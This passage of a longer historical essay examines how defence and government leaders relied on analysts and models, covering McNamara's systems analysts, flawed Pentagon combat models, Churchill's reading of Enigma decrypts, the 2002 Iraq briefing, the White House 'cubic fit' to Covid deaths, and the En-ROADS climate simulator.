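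Enthoven and Smith's figures were a powerful argument against building a larger force to destroy Soviet industry. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. On Enthoven and Smith's figures, if 2,200 weapons reached the Soviet Union, the first 200 would destroy 72% of its industry and the other 2,000 could destroy at most the remaining 28%. Each additional hundred would therefore destroy an average of no more than 1.4 percentage points, compared with 59 for the first hundred.

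The curve does not show how many warheads are enough, though, so McNamara set a standard. US forces had to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In the table, 100 warheads meet the industry target but not the population target, while 200 just reach the lower end of the population range. Enthoven and Smith openly described the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president and Congress had accepted.

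McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons could destroy over a third of the population and half of the industry. The industry figure is lower than the table's figure for 100 warheads, so he was either giving a minimum or using a different calculation.

A country must also own more weapons than it needs to deliver. In a hypothetical case where half of the American weapons survive a Soviet attack and four-fifths of those reach their targets, delivering 400 weapons requires a force of 1,000. If only a quarter survive, it requires 2,000. Despite the flattening curve, anyone who wanted a larger force could therefore argue that fewer weapons would survive. The planners also allowed a wide margin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to carry enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons.

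A more basic objection is that the analysts had chosen the targets. Cities and factories are limited in number and much easier to destroy than missile silos, which the Soviet Union could keep building. An earlier American strategy of sparing cities and striking military forces had required a much larger arsenal. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, said in 1996 that the new standard was primarily a device to "fend off the Air Force". On his account, the calculation served to win a budget dispute as well as to inform the Secretary.

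Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist who favours a different approach to deterrence, later complained of "unwarranted confidence" in setting force requirements by counting the weapons needed to threaten a list of targets. His criticism applies to the table. Its figures for destruction are precise, but they do not show whether the prospect of 52 million deaths would deter a Soviet leader in a crisis, which would depend on that leader. A reader could easily assume that deterrence had been estimated as precisely as destruction. Even the destruction was less certain than it looked, since official estimates of nuclear damage left out fire.

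Two military leaders reached the same general conclusion as the civilian analysts. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* records that Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, believed in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. General Maxwell Taylor of the Army said in 1960 that a few hundred missiles would deter it. Neither led the Air Force, which had the most to lose from a low number.

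### The officers' objection

Military officers had advised earlier Secretaries of Defense on which weapons to buy, and many resented the new systems analysts. General Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1963 that he was apprehensive about the "defense intellectuals" in Washington and considered them often over-confident. The political scientist Robert Art, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021), wrote that McNamara turned the career expert into a "novice" by requiring a cost-effectiveness study for every decision, because only McNamara and his small staff knew how to produce one. On this view, the analysts who checked the services' models for McNamara also cut him off from people who knew the weapons.

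The two sides fought hardest over the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the Air Force wanted. Enthoven's group drew on RAND's studies of strategic air power to argue that bombers sat on a few airfields, where Soviet missiles could destroy them. Officers answered that a commander could launch bombers on warning of an attack and call them back if the warning proved false, but could not call back a missile. Enthoven replied that the Air Force had to launch bombers on warning because they were so vulnerable on the ground. The Air Force took its case to its supporters in Congress. In March 1962, McNamara (1962) gave a congressional committee the secret figures off the record, and the bomber never went into service.

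Enthoven argued that a career spent on bombers tends to make a person favour more bombers, just as doctors prefer the treatments they trained in. A new weapon such as Polaris also had no senior officer to argue for it when the services bargained over money. Enthoven did not claim to know more about flying than the generals, and he thought it healthy for the Air Force to recommend more aircraft, as long as someone outside the services also gave the Secretary the arguments against buying them.

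This is a good reply to the charge that the office was unnecessary. It is a weaker reply to the charge of over-confidence, and some of the evidence for that charge comes from Enthoven himself. He once told a Senate committee that large errors in estimating the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. The next year, many weapons cost far more than his office had projected. Yet when his interviewer asked in 1968 whether systems analysis had ever led the department astray, he answered, "No, I think not". *How Much Is Enough?* is also an insider's account. *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of the book, noted that its authors wrote from a "special perch" in the office and made a strong case for McNamara.

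The line between officers and analysts was less clear than either side suggested. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, did his own studies of how to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a competition of sorts between that office and Systems Analysis. McNamara could therefore hear from two groups of analysts, one of which included an officer.

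Enthoven also described an experience relevant to MacKenzie's certainty trough. In the early 1960s he spent many hours calculating the effectiveness of different forces on a slide rule, which he thought had been important for understanding how the parts of the problem fitted together. He welcomed the later use of computers for much of this work because it left more time to question the assumptions, but analysts who arrived afterwards could start from the finished result, as their leaders did.

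### The office after McNamara

In December 1968 Enthoven said it would be "almost suicidal" for a Secretary of Defense to give up this kind of help, because a clear grasp of the facts was his only effective defence in politics. Richard Nixon became president a few weeks later and, as Enthoven remembered it, announced that he would root out "the whiz-kid approach" and in effect handed decisions back to the professional military. The office lost influence but survived. In the 1970s it became Program Analysis and Evaluation, and a 2009 law turned it into the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, or CAPE.

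CAPE gives the Secretary independent analysis of what major weapons cost and how well they perform, and it helps prepare the defence budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) puts CAPE's staff at 157 and its budget at $67.9 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The House of Representatives' version of the 2024 defence act would have abolished CAPE, but the final act kept the office and authorised the funding it had requested.

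Michael Payne, a former acting director nominated to run the office, answered questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025. He believed the office had enough authority and staff for its existing duties but called its computer systems and tools "antiquated".

That year the Pentagon made large cuts to a separate office that oversees the testing of new weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. So a Secretary can keep an independent office open and still lose much of its checking.

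## When did analysts fail to keep leaders from over-trusting models?

Alain Enthoven's office checked weapons studies for a Secretary of Defense who wanted them checked. Elsewhere in American defence, analysts often failed to keep leaders from over-trusting models. Some analysts did not know where their models were wrong. Others knew, but their doubts either never reached the leader or had no effect.

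In all these cases, bypassing the analyst removes little restraint on the leader, but if the analyst had unspoken doubts, the leader loses the chance to ask about them.

### Limits that analysts did not know

Shubik and Brewer (1972), in *Models, Simulations, and Games*, surveyed the Pentagon's active models for RAND, with help from GAO. They chose 135 of about 450 and sent a 70-page questionnaire to whoever knew each one best. They got 132 usable replies, mostly about computer models and simulations for evaluating weapons and forces.

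In 45% of cases, the respondent said nobody had run a sensitivity analysis. Outside reviewers had looked at 65 of the 132 models, but only 5 of the Air Force's 26. About a fifth of respondents were less than highly confident in their answer about what the model was for, or didn't say how confident they were. More than half opposed external review boards.

The replies about documentation, the written record of what a model assumes and how it works, look a little like MacKenzie's certainty trough. Seven of the 19 people who had funded or sponsored a model called its documentation excellent, while 12 of the 18 caretakers, who looked after the models, called the documentation average or poor. This is only weak evidence, because the groups are small and each person rated a different model.

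Shubik and Brewer also concluded that half the models had never led to a briefing, but their data do not establish this. Only 15 respondents said there had been no briefing, and another 56 did not know. The more models went without a briefing, the less alarming the other findings are, because a model that nobody presents to a leader is unlikely to mislead one.

Brewer (1975) blamed both sides in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, arguing that users did not know where a model's information came from and that the experts had given up responsibility for it through "disinterest, contempt, and ignorance".

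GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) drew on more than 900 reports and articles and on interviews with officials, officers and contractors. It examined how much anyone knew about the battles that the models simulated, rather than grading particular models, and judged the scientific understanding of conventional war to be "relatively primitive".

One of the auditors' examples was the breakpoint, the percentage of casualties at which a simulated unit stops fighting. Breakpoints determine who wins each engagement, and the auditors warned that a small change in one could drastically alter the whole model's policy implications. Modellers used breakpoints because they were mathematically convenient, even though the records of real battles did not fit the idea that casualty percentages make units stop fighting.

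A good match with history could also give false comfort. Many combat models descend from equations by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In a simple version, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Here B and R are the sizes of the two forces, and b and r measure how deadly each side's soldiers are. In 1954 J. H. Engel compared Lanchester's theory with the battle of Iwo Jima, and the calculated number of survivors stayed close to the real number for more than a month. Engel cautioned against concluding that he had validated the theory, and many studies of other battles contradicted it.

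A decade after GAO's audit, Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, called the Pentagon's approach to combat models "fatally flawed". Paul Davis worked at RAND, and Donald Blumenthal was a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Their paper grew out of a December 1989 workshop whose participants had all built and used military models. The paper therefore relies on insiders' testimony rather than a survey.

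They wrote that organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Officers could learn false lessons from such models. In many war games, attacks failed unless the attacker greatly outnumbered the defender, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

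The same paper contains a good argument for keeping analysts. Davis and Blumenthal thought a small, skilled team could know a model's limits and work around them. They warned that the risk of serious error rose enormously when people who had not helped develop a model used it as a "black box".

### Why nuclear planners left out fire

Analysts sometimes don't know about a model's limit because nobody has asked them to look for it. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden asks why, for about half a century, American estimates of nuclear damage counted blast but left out fire. Fire had burned much of Hiroshima, and Eden argues that the large weapons in later arsenals would usually destroy more by fire than by blast.

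Eden traces the omission of fire damage to the Second World War, when the US Air Force's doctrine was to destroy particular factories and other structures with explosives. After the war, Air Force intelligence hired structural engineers, who worked out how much pressure each type of building could withstand. Each round of research improved the blast estimates and gave planners more reason to use them. Fire research received little money and few specialists, so fire damage continued to look too unpredictable to calculate. Planners said it depended on the weather and on what the buildings contained.

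Leaders could over-trust their models without anyone hiding anything. The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues eventually developed a method for predicting fire damage, and the government came close to adopting it before dropping the work in the early 1990s.

Counting only blast damage makes sense for some purposes, such as when a planner must be certain of destroying a factory. But leaving out fire makes each warhead look less destructive than it is, which misleads a president who asks how many people an attack would kill or how many warheads are enough. The analysts who prepared the estimates could not easily correct this, because their manuals and training focused on blast.

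### How a range becomes a single number

Analysts who know a model's limits may still fail to convey them to the leader. One reason is what James March and Herbert Simon called "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). When people pass on conclusions without the evidence, the doubts are lost, and the recipient has to decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon did not regard this as misconduct. No leader can read all the evidence, so somebody has to summarise it, and whoever does gains influence over the decision.

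Suppose the modeller in the country that is short of hospital beds writes, "The beds will fill in 16 to 28 days, most likely 20. We have too few case counts to be more exact." The head of the unit has room for one sentence and writes "about 20 days (range 16 to 28)", leaving out the reason for the range. An official condensing five reports into one page shortens this to "about 20 days". The minister's slide reads "Day 20: beds full". Each person has summarised the previous version fairly, but the slide no longer shows any uncertainty for the minister to ask about.

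An Army planning figure lost its caveats in much the same way, but over 15 years. In 1954 two officers, A. D. Hulse and N. W. Parsons, studied how fast American units had advanced in the Second World War. In the 32 infantry attacks Parsons studied, the rate of advance ranged from 13.4 to 1,760 yards an hour. They published tables of ranges for different kinds of terrain and resistance, which other analysts then adapted. GAO reprinted a history of the changes written by the Research Analysis Corporation, an Army contractor.

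| Year | Who changed the tables | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Hulse and Parsons | First version: 50 ranges, from successful attacks only, mainly by battalions |
| 1957 | Continental Army Command | Ratios of attackers to defenders replaced verbal descriptions of resistance as the main headings |
| 1958 | Continental Army Command | 30 ranges remained; "battalions" became "units" |
| 1959–60 | Army War College | 720 single rates replaced the ranges, with no sources |
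| 1963 | Research Analysis Corporation | Hourly rates for battalions became daily rates for divisions, which are many times larger |
| 1969 | Army force planners | The rates became part of a computer model for planning the Army's forces |

In the 1954 tables, an infantry battalion attacking through wooded, hilly country against moderate resistance advanced 200 to 500 yards an hour. By 1960, each such case had a single number instead of a range. The 1963 analysts converted hourly rates to daily ones by estimating how long troops would be moving each day, partly from a study of only two campaigns in Korea. They estimated 7.2 hours a day for an attack on a prepared position at odds of four to one.

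They also multiplied each rate by the attack's chance of success. If an attack has a 50% chance of gaining four miles and otherwise gains nothing, the table shows two miles, even though no single attack gains exactly two miles.

Hulse and Parsons gave ranges, acknowledged that they had left out important factors, and labelled one table as being for use in map exercises. Later analysts dropped these qualifications one by one. By the time of GAO's audit, the rates that different NATO countries used differed by a factor of three to five, and estimates of how long the alliance would have to mobilise depended on those rates.

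When GAO sent the Pentagon a draft of its report, officials replied that top decision-makers did not rely heavily on particular models. They wrote that studies reached these leaders, but the details of how a model worked seldom went beyond the study's director, who judged how much to trust the model. A good director could throw out a bad result, but everyone above the director received conclusions they had no means to question, which is known as uncertainty absorption.

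GAO cited a study of how many tanks to keep in reserve for a war. Program Analysis and Evaluation, the successor to Enthoven's office, had produced the study, and it had gone to senior officials as an issue paper. A single analyst had run the model from beginning to end, and the model had no documentation.

Analysts sometimes gave leaders conflicting estimates without explaining how uncertain they were. In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts to its forces, policymakers asked for the minimum number of divisions it needed to cover the front. Davis and Blumenthal report that the estimates ranged from 15 to 45. The analysts presenting them did not at first discuss the uncertainties or acknowledge that the analyses disagreed.

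### The missile-defence dispute of 1969

Analysts may also leave out doubts to win an argument. In 1969 President Nixon asked Congress to pay for Safeguard, a missile defense system that would protect the silos of American Minuteman missiles. Senators wanted to know how many Minutemen would survive a Soviet first strike without it. George Rathjens, a scientist who opposed Safeguard, said about a quarter. Albert Wohlstetter, who was known for his bomber-base study at RAND, supported Safeguard and said about 5%.

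A modest difference in assumptions can produce a gap of that size. Suppose the Soviets aim two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo, the silo has a 25% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.5). If each has a 79% chance, the silo has about a 4% chance of surviving (0.21 × 0.21). The hypothetical missile described earlier would have a 50% chance of destroying the silo if it landed within 300 metres of the target half the time, and a 79% chance if it landed within 200 metres half the time. Rathjens and Wohlstetter disagreed about how strong the silos were, which warheads the Soviet missiles would carry and whether the attackers could make up for missiles that failed.

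Wohlstetter complained to the Operations Research Society of America, the analysts' professional body, about how Safeguard's opponents had used analysis. In September 1971 the society's committee reported that it largely agreed with him, finding that Rathjens and some of his allies had often given misleading or mistaken analyses. The report included guidelines for analysts to state their assumptions explicitly and keep analysis separate from advocacy. About two years later, GAO attached guidelines with the same title to a review of Pentagon models.

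The scientists whom the committee criticised had refused to take part, and some members of the society thought it had no right to judge them. Critics also complained that the committee had not examined the government's case for Safeguard as closely. Even an exact figure for surviving Minutemen would not have settled the question, since the United States also had bombers and submarines. Some of what the committee criticised looks more like error than concealment, so the dispute is not a clear example of analysts withholding their doubts.

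Shubik and Brewer drew a more hopeful lesson from the exchange. They praised it because both sides had technically competent people and comparable data, and they wanted Congress to have its own experts so that more disputes would be like it. The senators did at least hear both numbers before they split 50–50 on Safeguard and let it go ahead, but the committee didn't give its verdict until two years later.

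### Doubts about the Vietnam hamlet scores

Analysts in Enthoven's office recorded doubts about one of the best-known measures of the Vietnam War. The Hamlet Evaluation System, a simple decision model begun in 1967, estimated how much of rural South Vietnam the government controlled. Every month, American advisers rated each hamlet in their district from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, such as schools and clinics. A computer combined the ratings into a grade for each hamlet, then added up how many people lived in hamlets with each grade to produce a percentage that a president could quote.

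A hamlet's overall grade could hide poor security. If A counts as five points and E as one, a hamlet that averages D for security and B for development scores three points, or C. The official summaries counted C as "relatively secure", though guerrillas might still come every night. An adviser might also be responsible for dozens of hamlets, speak no Vietnamese and depend on local officials who wanted good scores.

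By the end of 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System classed about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population as relatively secure. Johnson administration officials cited this figure as they tried to persuade the public that the war was going well. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive.

The Office of Systems Analysis had been publishing a classified report on the war, in which its analysts questioned the hamlet figures. They found that much of the apparent gain in 1967 came from changes in how the system counted people rather than changes in the hamlets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the report's wide circulation. Officials who wanted to show progress could get the percentage from the command in Saigon without the analysts' doubts.

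So it is only partly right to say that the analysts were ignored. McNamara, whom they served, had lost much of his faith in the war by then and needed their warning less than others did. Most of the people quoting the percentage worked for someone else. An analyst who doubts a number can, at best, restrain the leader they work for, and another leader may get the same number from a more confident source.

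The system was better than this history suggests. Thomas Thayer, who edited the analysts' report, thought it was useful for following trends if readers knew its weaknesses. In a later version, advisers answered more factual questions and could not see how the computer would turn their answers into a grade. The criticism improved the system but came too late to change what officials said in 1967.

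Analysts' complaints about models in general were no more effective. In 1973 GAO recommended that the Pentagon arrange regular independent reviews of its models. Five years later, Brewer found no sign that any had taken place.

### Who found the faults?

Defenders of systems analysis can reply that the profession did some checking of its own work, since nearly all of this evidence comes from analysts. Shubik was a consultant to RAND, and Brewer, Davis and J. A. Stockfisch worked there. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) cites Stockfisch's 1975 recommendation that the Pentagon move talent from building models to "fundamental empirical work". GAO's auditors relied heavily on these critics. The Research Analysis Corporation published the history of how its own 1963 manual had confused battalions with divisions.

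The audits also set out to find faults. They could not count how often an analyst quietly talked a general out of a bad estimate, because such conversations rarely leave a record. A model that nobody has validated can still be useful. In *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, James Hodges of RAND described ways to use one honestly, such as the *a fortiori* reasoning that Enthoven applied to oil imports. An analyst who uses a model this way can restrain a leader without knowing whether the model is right.

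This is a good defence of analysts as critics of one another, but a much weaker defence of them as a check on leaders, mainly because the criticism came so late. Criticism of the 1963 error about divisions came nine years later, in the published history, and by then the rates were part of the Army's planning. The government left fire out of its damage estimates for decades. The missile-defence dispute is the exception. Wohlstetter challenged Rathjens's figure while senators were still deciding, because he had a rival case to make.

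Publishing the models' faults did not fix them either. GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987) found that the Pentagon still needed better procedures for assessing whether its simulations were credible. In 1991, Davis and Blumenthal made many of the same complaints that Shubik and Brewer had made in 1972. Davis's *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010) still urged modellers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset and conceded that this went against common practice in organisations. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, has described the modelling community as long aware of the "base of sand" problem and slow to address it.

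Analysts had reasons to keep criticism of their work from the people who paid for it. One observer told Davis and Blumenthal that analysts competed so fiercely for money and senior officers' attention that exposing one's work to professional critique was "to commit suicide". Lahsen's climate modellers grew attached to their models, but competition could have kept these analysts quiet even if they felt no such attachment.

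The cases suggest that analysts restrained leaders only when someone with access to the calculations had a reason to challenge them and could reach the leader before the decision. McNamara arranged this by making Enthoven and the Army Secretary go through each other's figures on missile defence. The Senate had it in 1969 because Safeguard had determined opponents and supporters. An intermediary gave a leader very little protection when that person was the only analyst and had inherited a table of numbers from another office.

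## What happened when earlier leaders went around their analysts?

A leader who suspects that a summary leaves out analysts' doubts can ask for the material behind it. Direct access avoids uncertainty absorption, because the leader sees the evidence as well as someone's conclusion, but the leader must then judge that evidence, often without knowing how it was collected. Leaders did this long before language models existed, with mixed results. Someone else had usually selected the material, translated it or set up the computer, and it mattered a great deal who that was.

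### Churchill's decrypts

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read messages that German forces had enciphered on Enigma machines. Generals in the field normally received only summaries or paraphrases, which hid where the information came from. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, wanted the originals and received a file of them every day. Stafford (2010), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, suggests that Churchill liked them partly because he could use them to argue with his military chiefs as an equal and to press generals who were slow to act.

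In the spring of 1941, decrypts showed Churchill that Germany had begun moving armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then stopped when a revolt in Yugoslavia upset its plans. He concluded that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union, and on 3 April he sent Stalin a warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1941). Britain's intelligence committees mostly took the German build-up for pressure on Moscow and did not firmly expect an invasion until June. Stalin ignored the warning, and Germany invaded on 22 June. To protect the codebreakers, Churchill had falsely attributed his correct report to "a trusted agent" (International Churchill Society, 2013).

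A month after that warning, Churchill read another decrypt too hopefully. It described the German troops in North Africa as "thoroughly exhausted" and able only to hold their ground until the 15th Panzer Division and other reinforcements arrived. Gilbert (2011), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, quotes Churchill's comment that the "actual text" was "more impressive than paraphrase". Churchill sent the full translation to General Archibald Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, and pressed him to attack. Wavell's attacks in mid-May and mid-June both failed. He had warned London beforehand that he doubted the second would succeed.

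The message was genuine, but it described a single moment, and by June the 15th Panzer Division had arrived. A lecture published by King's College London (1992) adds that the Enigma decrypts still came only from the German air force, so Churchill had a partial view of the army Wavell was about to fight. A paraphrase would have lost the phrase "thoroughly exhausted", and that might have helped, because vivid wording makes evidence more persuasive without making it stronger.

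German commanders also had a reason to complain, because it might get them fuel and tanks. Churchill learned to allow for this. In December 1942 he told General Harold Alexander that he was "discounting the enemy's natural tendency to exaggerate his difficulties", though he still hoped Alexander could attack Tripoli earlier than planned. An analyst would have made the same correction. By then Churchill had been reading decrypts for more than two years and had often learned within days whether they were right. In November 1941, one decrypt gave details of the aviation fuel on board two ships bound for Benghazi. Churchill telegraphed the admiral in the Mediterranean, and within 24 hours both ships had been sunk. The admiral already had the information, so Churchill's telegram only added pressure.

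Reading the original intercepts could not help when the answer was not in them. On 6 December 1941, Churchill read an order from Tokyo telling the Japanese ambassador in London to destroy most of his codes. He knew that Japan was about to attack someone. But Stafford found no hint of the target in anything Churchill read during the 48 hours before Pearl Harbor, and officials in London and Washington thought the Philippines and South-East Asia most likely.

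### The Iraq briefing of 2002

Churchill's generals saw many of the same decrypts and could argue with his reading of them. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had less chance to respond to a briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda that went to the White House.

The briefing came from the Pentagon's policy office, which Douglas Feith ran. In January 2002, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz told Feith to assess the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith's staff gathered no intelligence of their own. They reviewed the intelligence agencies' reports and reached different conclusions than the agencies had. The senior officials they briefed therefore heard about the raw reports from people who were not responsible for judging how reliable each source was.

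Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, gave the following account at a 2007 hearing, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008). On 25 July 2002, a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst on loan to Feith's office wrote a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". A senior DIA analyst answered all 26 of its points and disagreed with more than half. In August the policy staff turned the paper into a briefing for the Secretary of Defense and then for George Tenet, the head of the CIA. Tenet called it "useful", but he later told Gimble's investigators that he disagreed with it and was only trying to end the meeting politely.

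In September, Feith's staff briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff. This version differed from the one Tenet had seen, and in one slide the staff complained of "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed the evidence. The agencies had no notice of the meeting and no chance to comment.

The slides described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, a claim that the CIA and the DIA disavowed, according to the inspector general's report quoted in *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (Office of Senator Carl Levin, 2007). The slides also listed a "known contact" in Prague between Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies agreed that nobody could verify the meeting, and Gimble told the senators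 that later evidence had shown it did not happen. According to a Washington Post report quoted in In These Times' *Declassified DoD Report Confirms No Iraq-al Qaeda Link Before War*, captured documents and interrogations of Saddam Hussein and two former aides confirmed that his government had not cooperated directly with al-Qaeda.

Gimble found the briefing legal and authorised, but "inappropriate", because it did not make clear where it differed from the agencies' consensus. He did not object to a second opinion, as long as the presenter gave both sides.

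Feith's defenders thought the agencies had needed to be challenged. In its reply to a draft of the report, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (2007) quoted a Senate committee's finding that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work. Senator James Inhofe said that some analysts went back to their files and found reports they had overlooked. Gimble agreed that the analysts had looked again, but his understanding was that they had changed little.

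It is hard to know whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing and had criticised Feith for years, argued that officials' public statements were closer to Feith's view than to the agencies'. Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, kept suggesting that the Prague meeting might have taken place. But Wolfowitz had asked for the assessment, perhaps because he already suspected a link.

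The agencies did much worse on Iraq's weapons. Their October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical ones again and had restarted its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission (2005), an official inquiry, told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that a Senate committee had already found the main judgements overstated or unsupported. The CIA published a review that attributed the errors to old information and untested assumptions.

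One mistake concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most of the agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* objects that analysts ended up treating even evidence against the theory as support for it. The commission accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, given its history, and found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It criticised them for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

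Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials seriously doubted him before the Iraq war. Their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, although he was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations.

The agencies were right about al-Qaeda and badly wrong about the weapons, and a leader could not have known in advance when to go around them. Going around the official weapons estimate might have helped Powell if it had led him to the people who doubted Curveball, but reading Curveball's own reports might only have made the story more convincing. The commission advised the president to keep his analysts and question them harder, to the point of discomfort if necessary, until they explained what they did not know.

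### Epidemic models in Britain and the United States

When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, British ministers received epidemic modelling mostly through SPI-M-O. Its modellers compared their separate analyses and agreed a consensus statement, which often gave a range instead of one team's figure.

Pooling models cannot make up for data that every team lacks. According to an official UK government account, modellers initially had to work from first principles and the first figures from China and elsewhere. That helps explain why a committee with several models was still too slow to see how fast cases were doubling in March.

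According to the same account, understanding of what modelling could and could not provide "developed markedly" during the pandemic, which implies that it started out fairly poor. Ministers and modellers both contributed to the problem. Graham Medley, the committee's chair, told the Covid inquiry that the government never said what it would count as a successful outcome, or even a "less worse" one, as openDemocracy reports. Modellers could therefore describe what a policy might do to infections without knowing whether ministers would consider the result a success. A careful consensus statement also does not guarantee that the prime minister understands it. The inquiry saw a diary entry from May 2020 in which Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, called Boris Johnson "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools.

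In Washington, the epidemiologists' models in late March projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths in the best case. emptywheel's *Live and Let Die* (2020), a post on a blog hostile to the administration, quotes a press account that President Donald Trump was impatient to reopen the economy and wanted data to justify it. According to that account, a small team under the economist Kevin Hassett, who had no background in infectious disease, then built its own analysis.

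On 5 May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a graph that included a "cubic fit" to daily deaths. People who knew the model told the Washington Post that it showed deaths falling to almost zero by 15 May. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reports that Hassett made the model with a basic Excel function.

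A cubic curve has the form

y = a + bt + ct² + dt³

where t is the time since the start. The software picks the four numbers a, b, c and d that bring the curve closest to the past data. None of them represents infections, contacts between people or anything else about a disease. When t doubles, the term bt also doubles, but dt³ grows eightfold, so the last term takes over as the curve runs further into the future. If d is negative, the curve eventually plunges, whatever the epidemic is doing. The curve can follow past deaths closely and still be useless for next week's.

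StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), written by statisticians in New Zealand, compared the curve with a forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which showed deaths continuing until August. The post called even that forecast optimistic and cited the virologist Trevor Bedford, who expected deaths to level off for a while instead of falling quickly. IHME had recently almost doubled its forecast, to 134,475 deaths by early August, according to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020). On 15 May, more than a thousand Americans were still dying each day, and the total passed 150,000 before the end of July.

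Accounts of the curve's purpose conflicted. In a tweet quoted in Just the Social Facts' *What were they thinking* (2020), the council called it a curve-fitting exercise "to better visualize observed data". But according to a press report quoted in Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020), White House officials had been using the "cubic model", among others, to make decisions about reopening. Smoothing past data is a reasonable use of a cubic, but it gives no reason to extend the curve beyond the last observation. It is unclear how much weight Trump himself put on the extended part.

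Trump still had analysts, since Hassett was an intermediary too. When the epidemiologists' answer was unwelcome, Trump could turn to Hassett's group, which knew less about epidemics. Outside scrutiny worked better than it had with the 2002 Iraq slides, which critics could not see until 2007. Outsiders attacked the council's graph within hours of its publication, and Jason Furman, who had chaired the council under President Obama, said it might be the lowest point in the council's 74-year history.

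### A climate simulator that policymakers run themselves

En-ROADS is a climate simulator designed to give leaders direct access to a decision model. Climate Interactive, a non-profit, developed it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A user moves sliders for policies such as a carbon price or a subsidy for renewable energy, and the projected temperature for 2100 changes almost at once. A senator who thinks planting trees will be enough can try it and see how little the temperature changes, without waiting a month for someone else to return with an answer. More than 130 members of the US Congress have used En-ROADS, according to the developer's text in *The En-ROADS Climate Solutions Simulator* on downes.ca.

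The leader skips the analyst's briefing but still depends on analysts, who chose the model's scope, checked its data and decided which sliders to include. People can use En-ROADS alone online, but most use it in a group with a trained facilitator. A team that built a similar tool for plastics treaty negotiators copied this arrangement. *Using Game Design to Inform a Plastics Treaty* (2023) describes how the team's facilitators first explained the science and then invited policymakers to explore their own questions. Presenters initially listed every feature, but later they started with a simple overview and gave details in response to questions. The team could change a policy's code during the meeting.

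*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* tested whether using the En-ROADS simulator changed what politicians said in public. The study classified nearly 1.7 million tweets from 140 policymakers who used En-ROADS and 447 who did not. Users tweeted significantly more afterwards about the urgency and scale of climate change, and about the policies with the largest effects. The result for urgency and scale remained after the researchers controlled for stable differences between policymakers and for events in particular months.

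But the policymakers had chosen whether to take part, and those who did tended to tweet more about climate change anyway. Statistical controls can adjust for a politician's usual level of interest, but they can't rule out that someone signed up for a session just as that interest was growing.

Other evaluations studied members of the public. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) evaluated a role-playing game based on En-ROADS. According to Climate Interactive's *Interactive Simulations Drive Real-World Action* (2025), the game had more than 1,200 participants, many of whom took action on climate change in the following months and credited the game. Some of the researchers had developed the simulator, and participants may misjudge why they acted.

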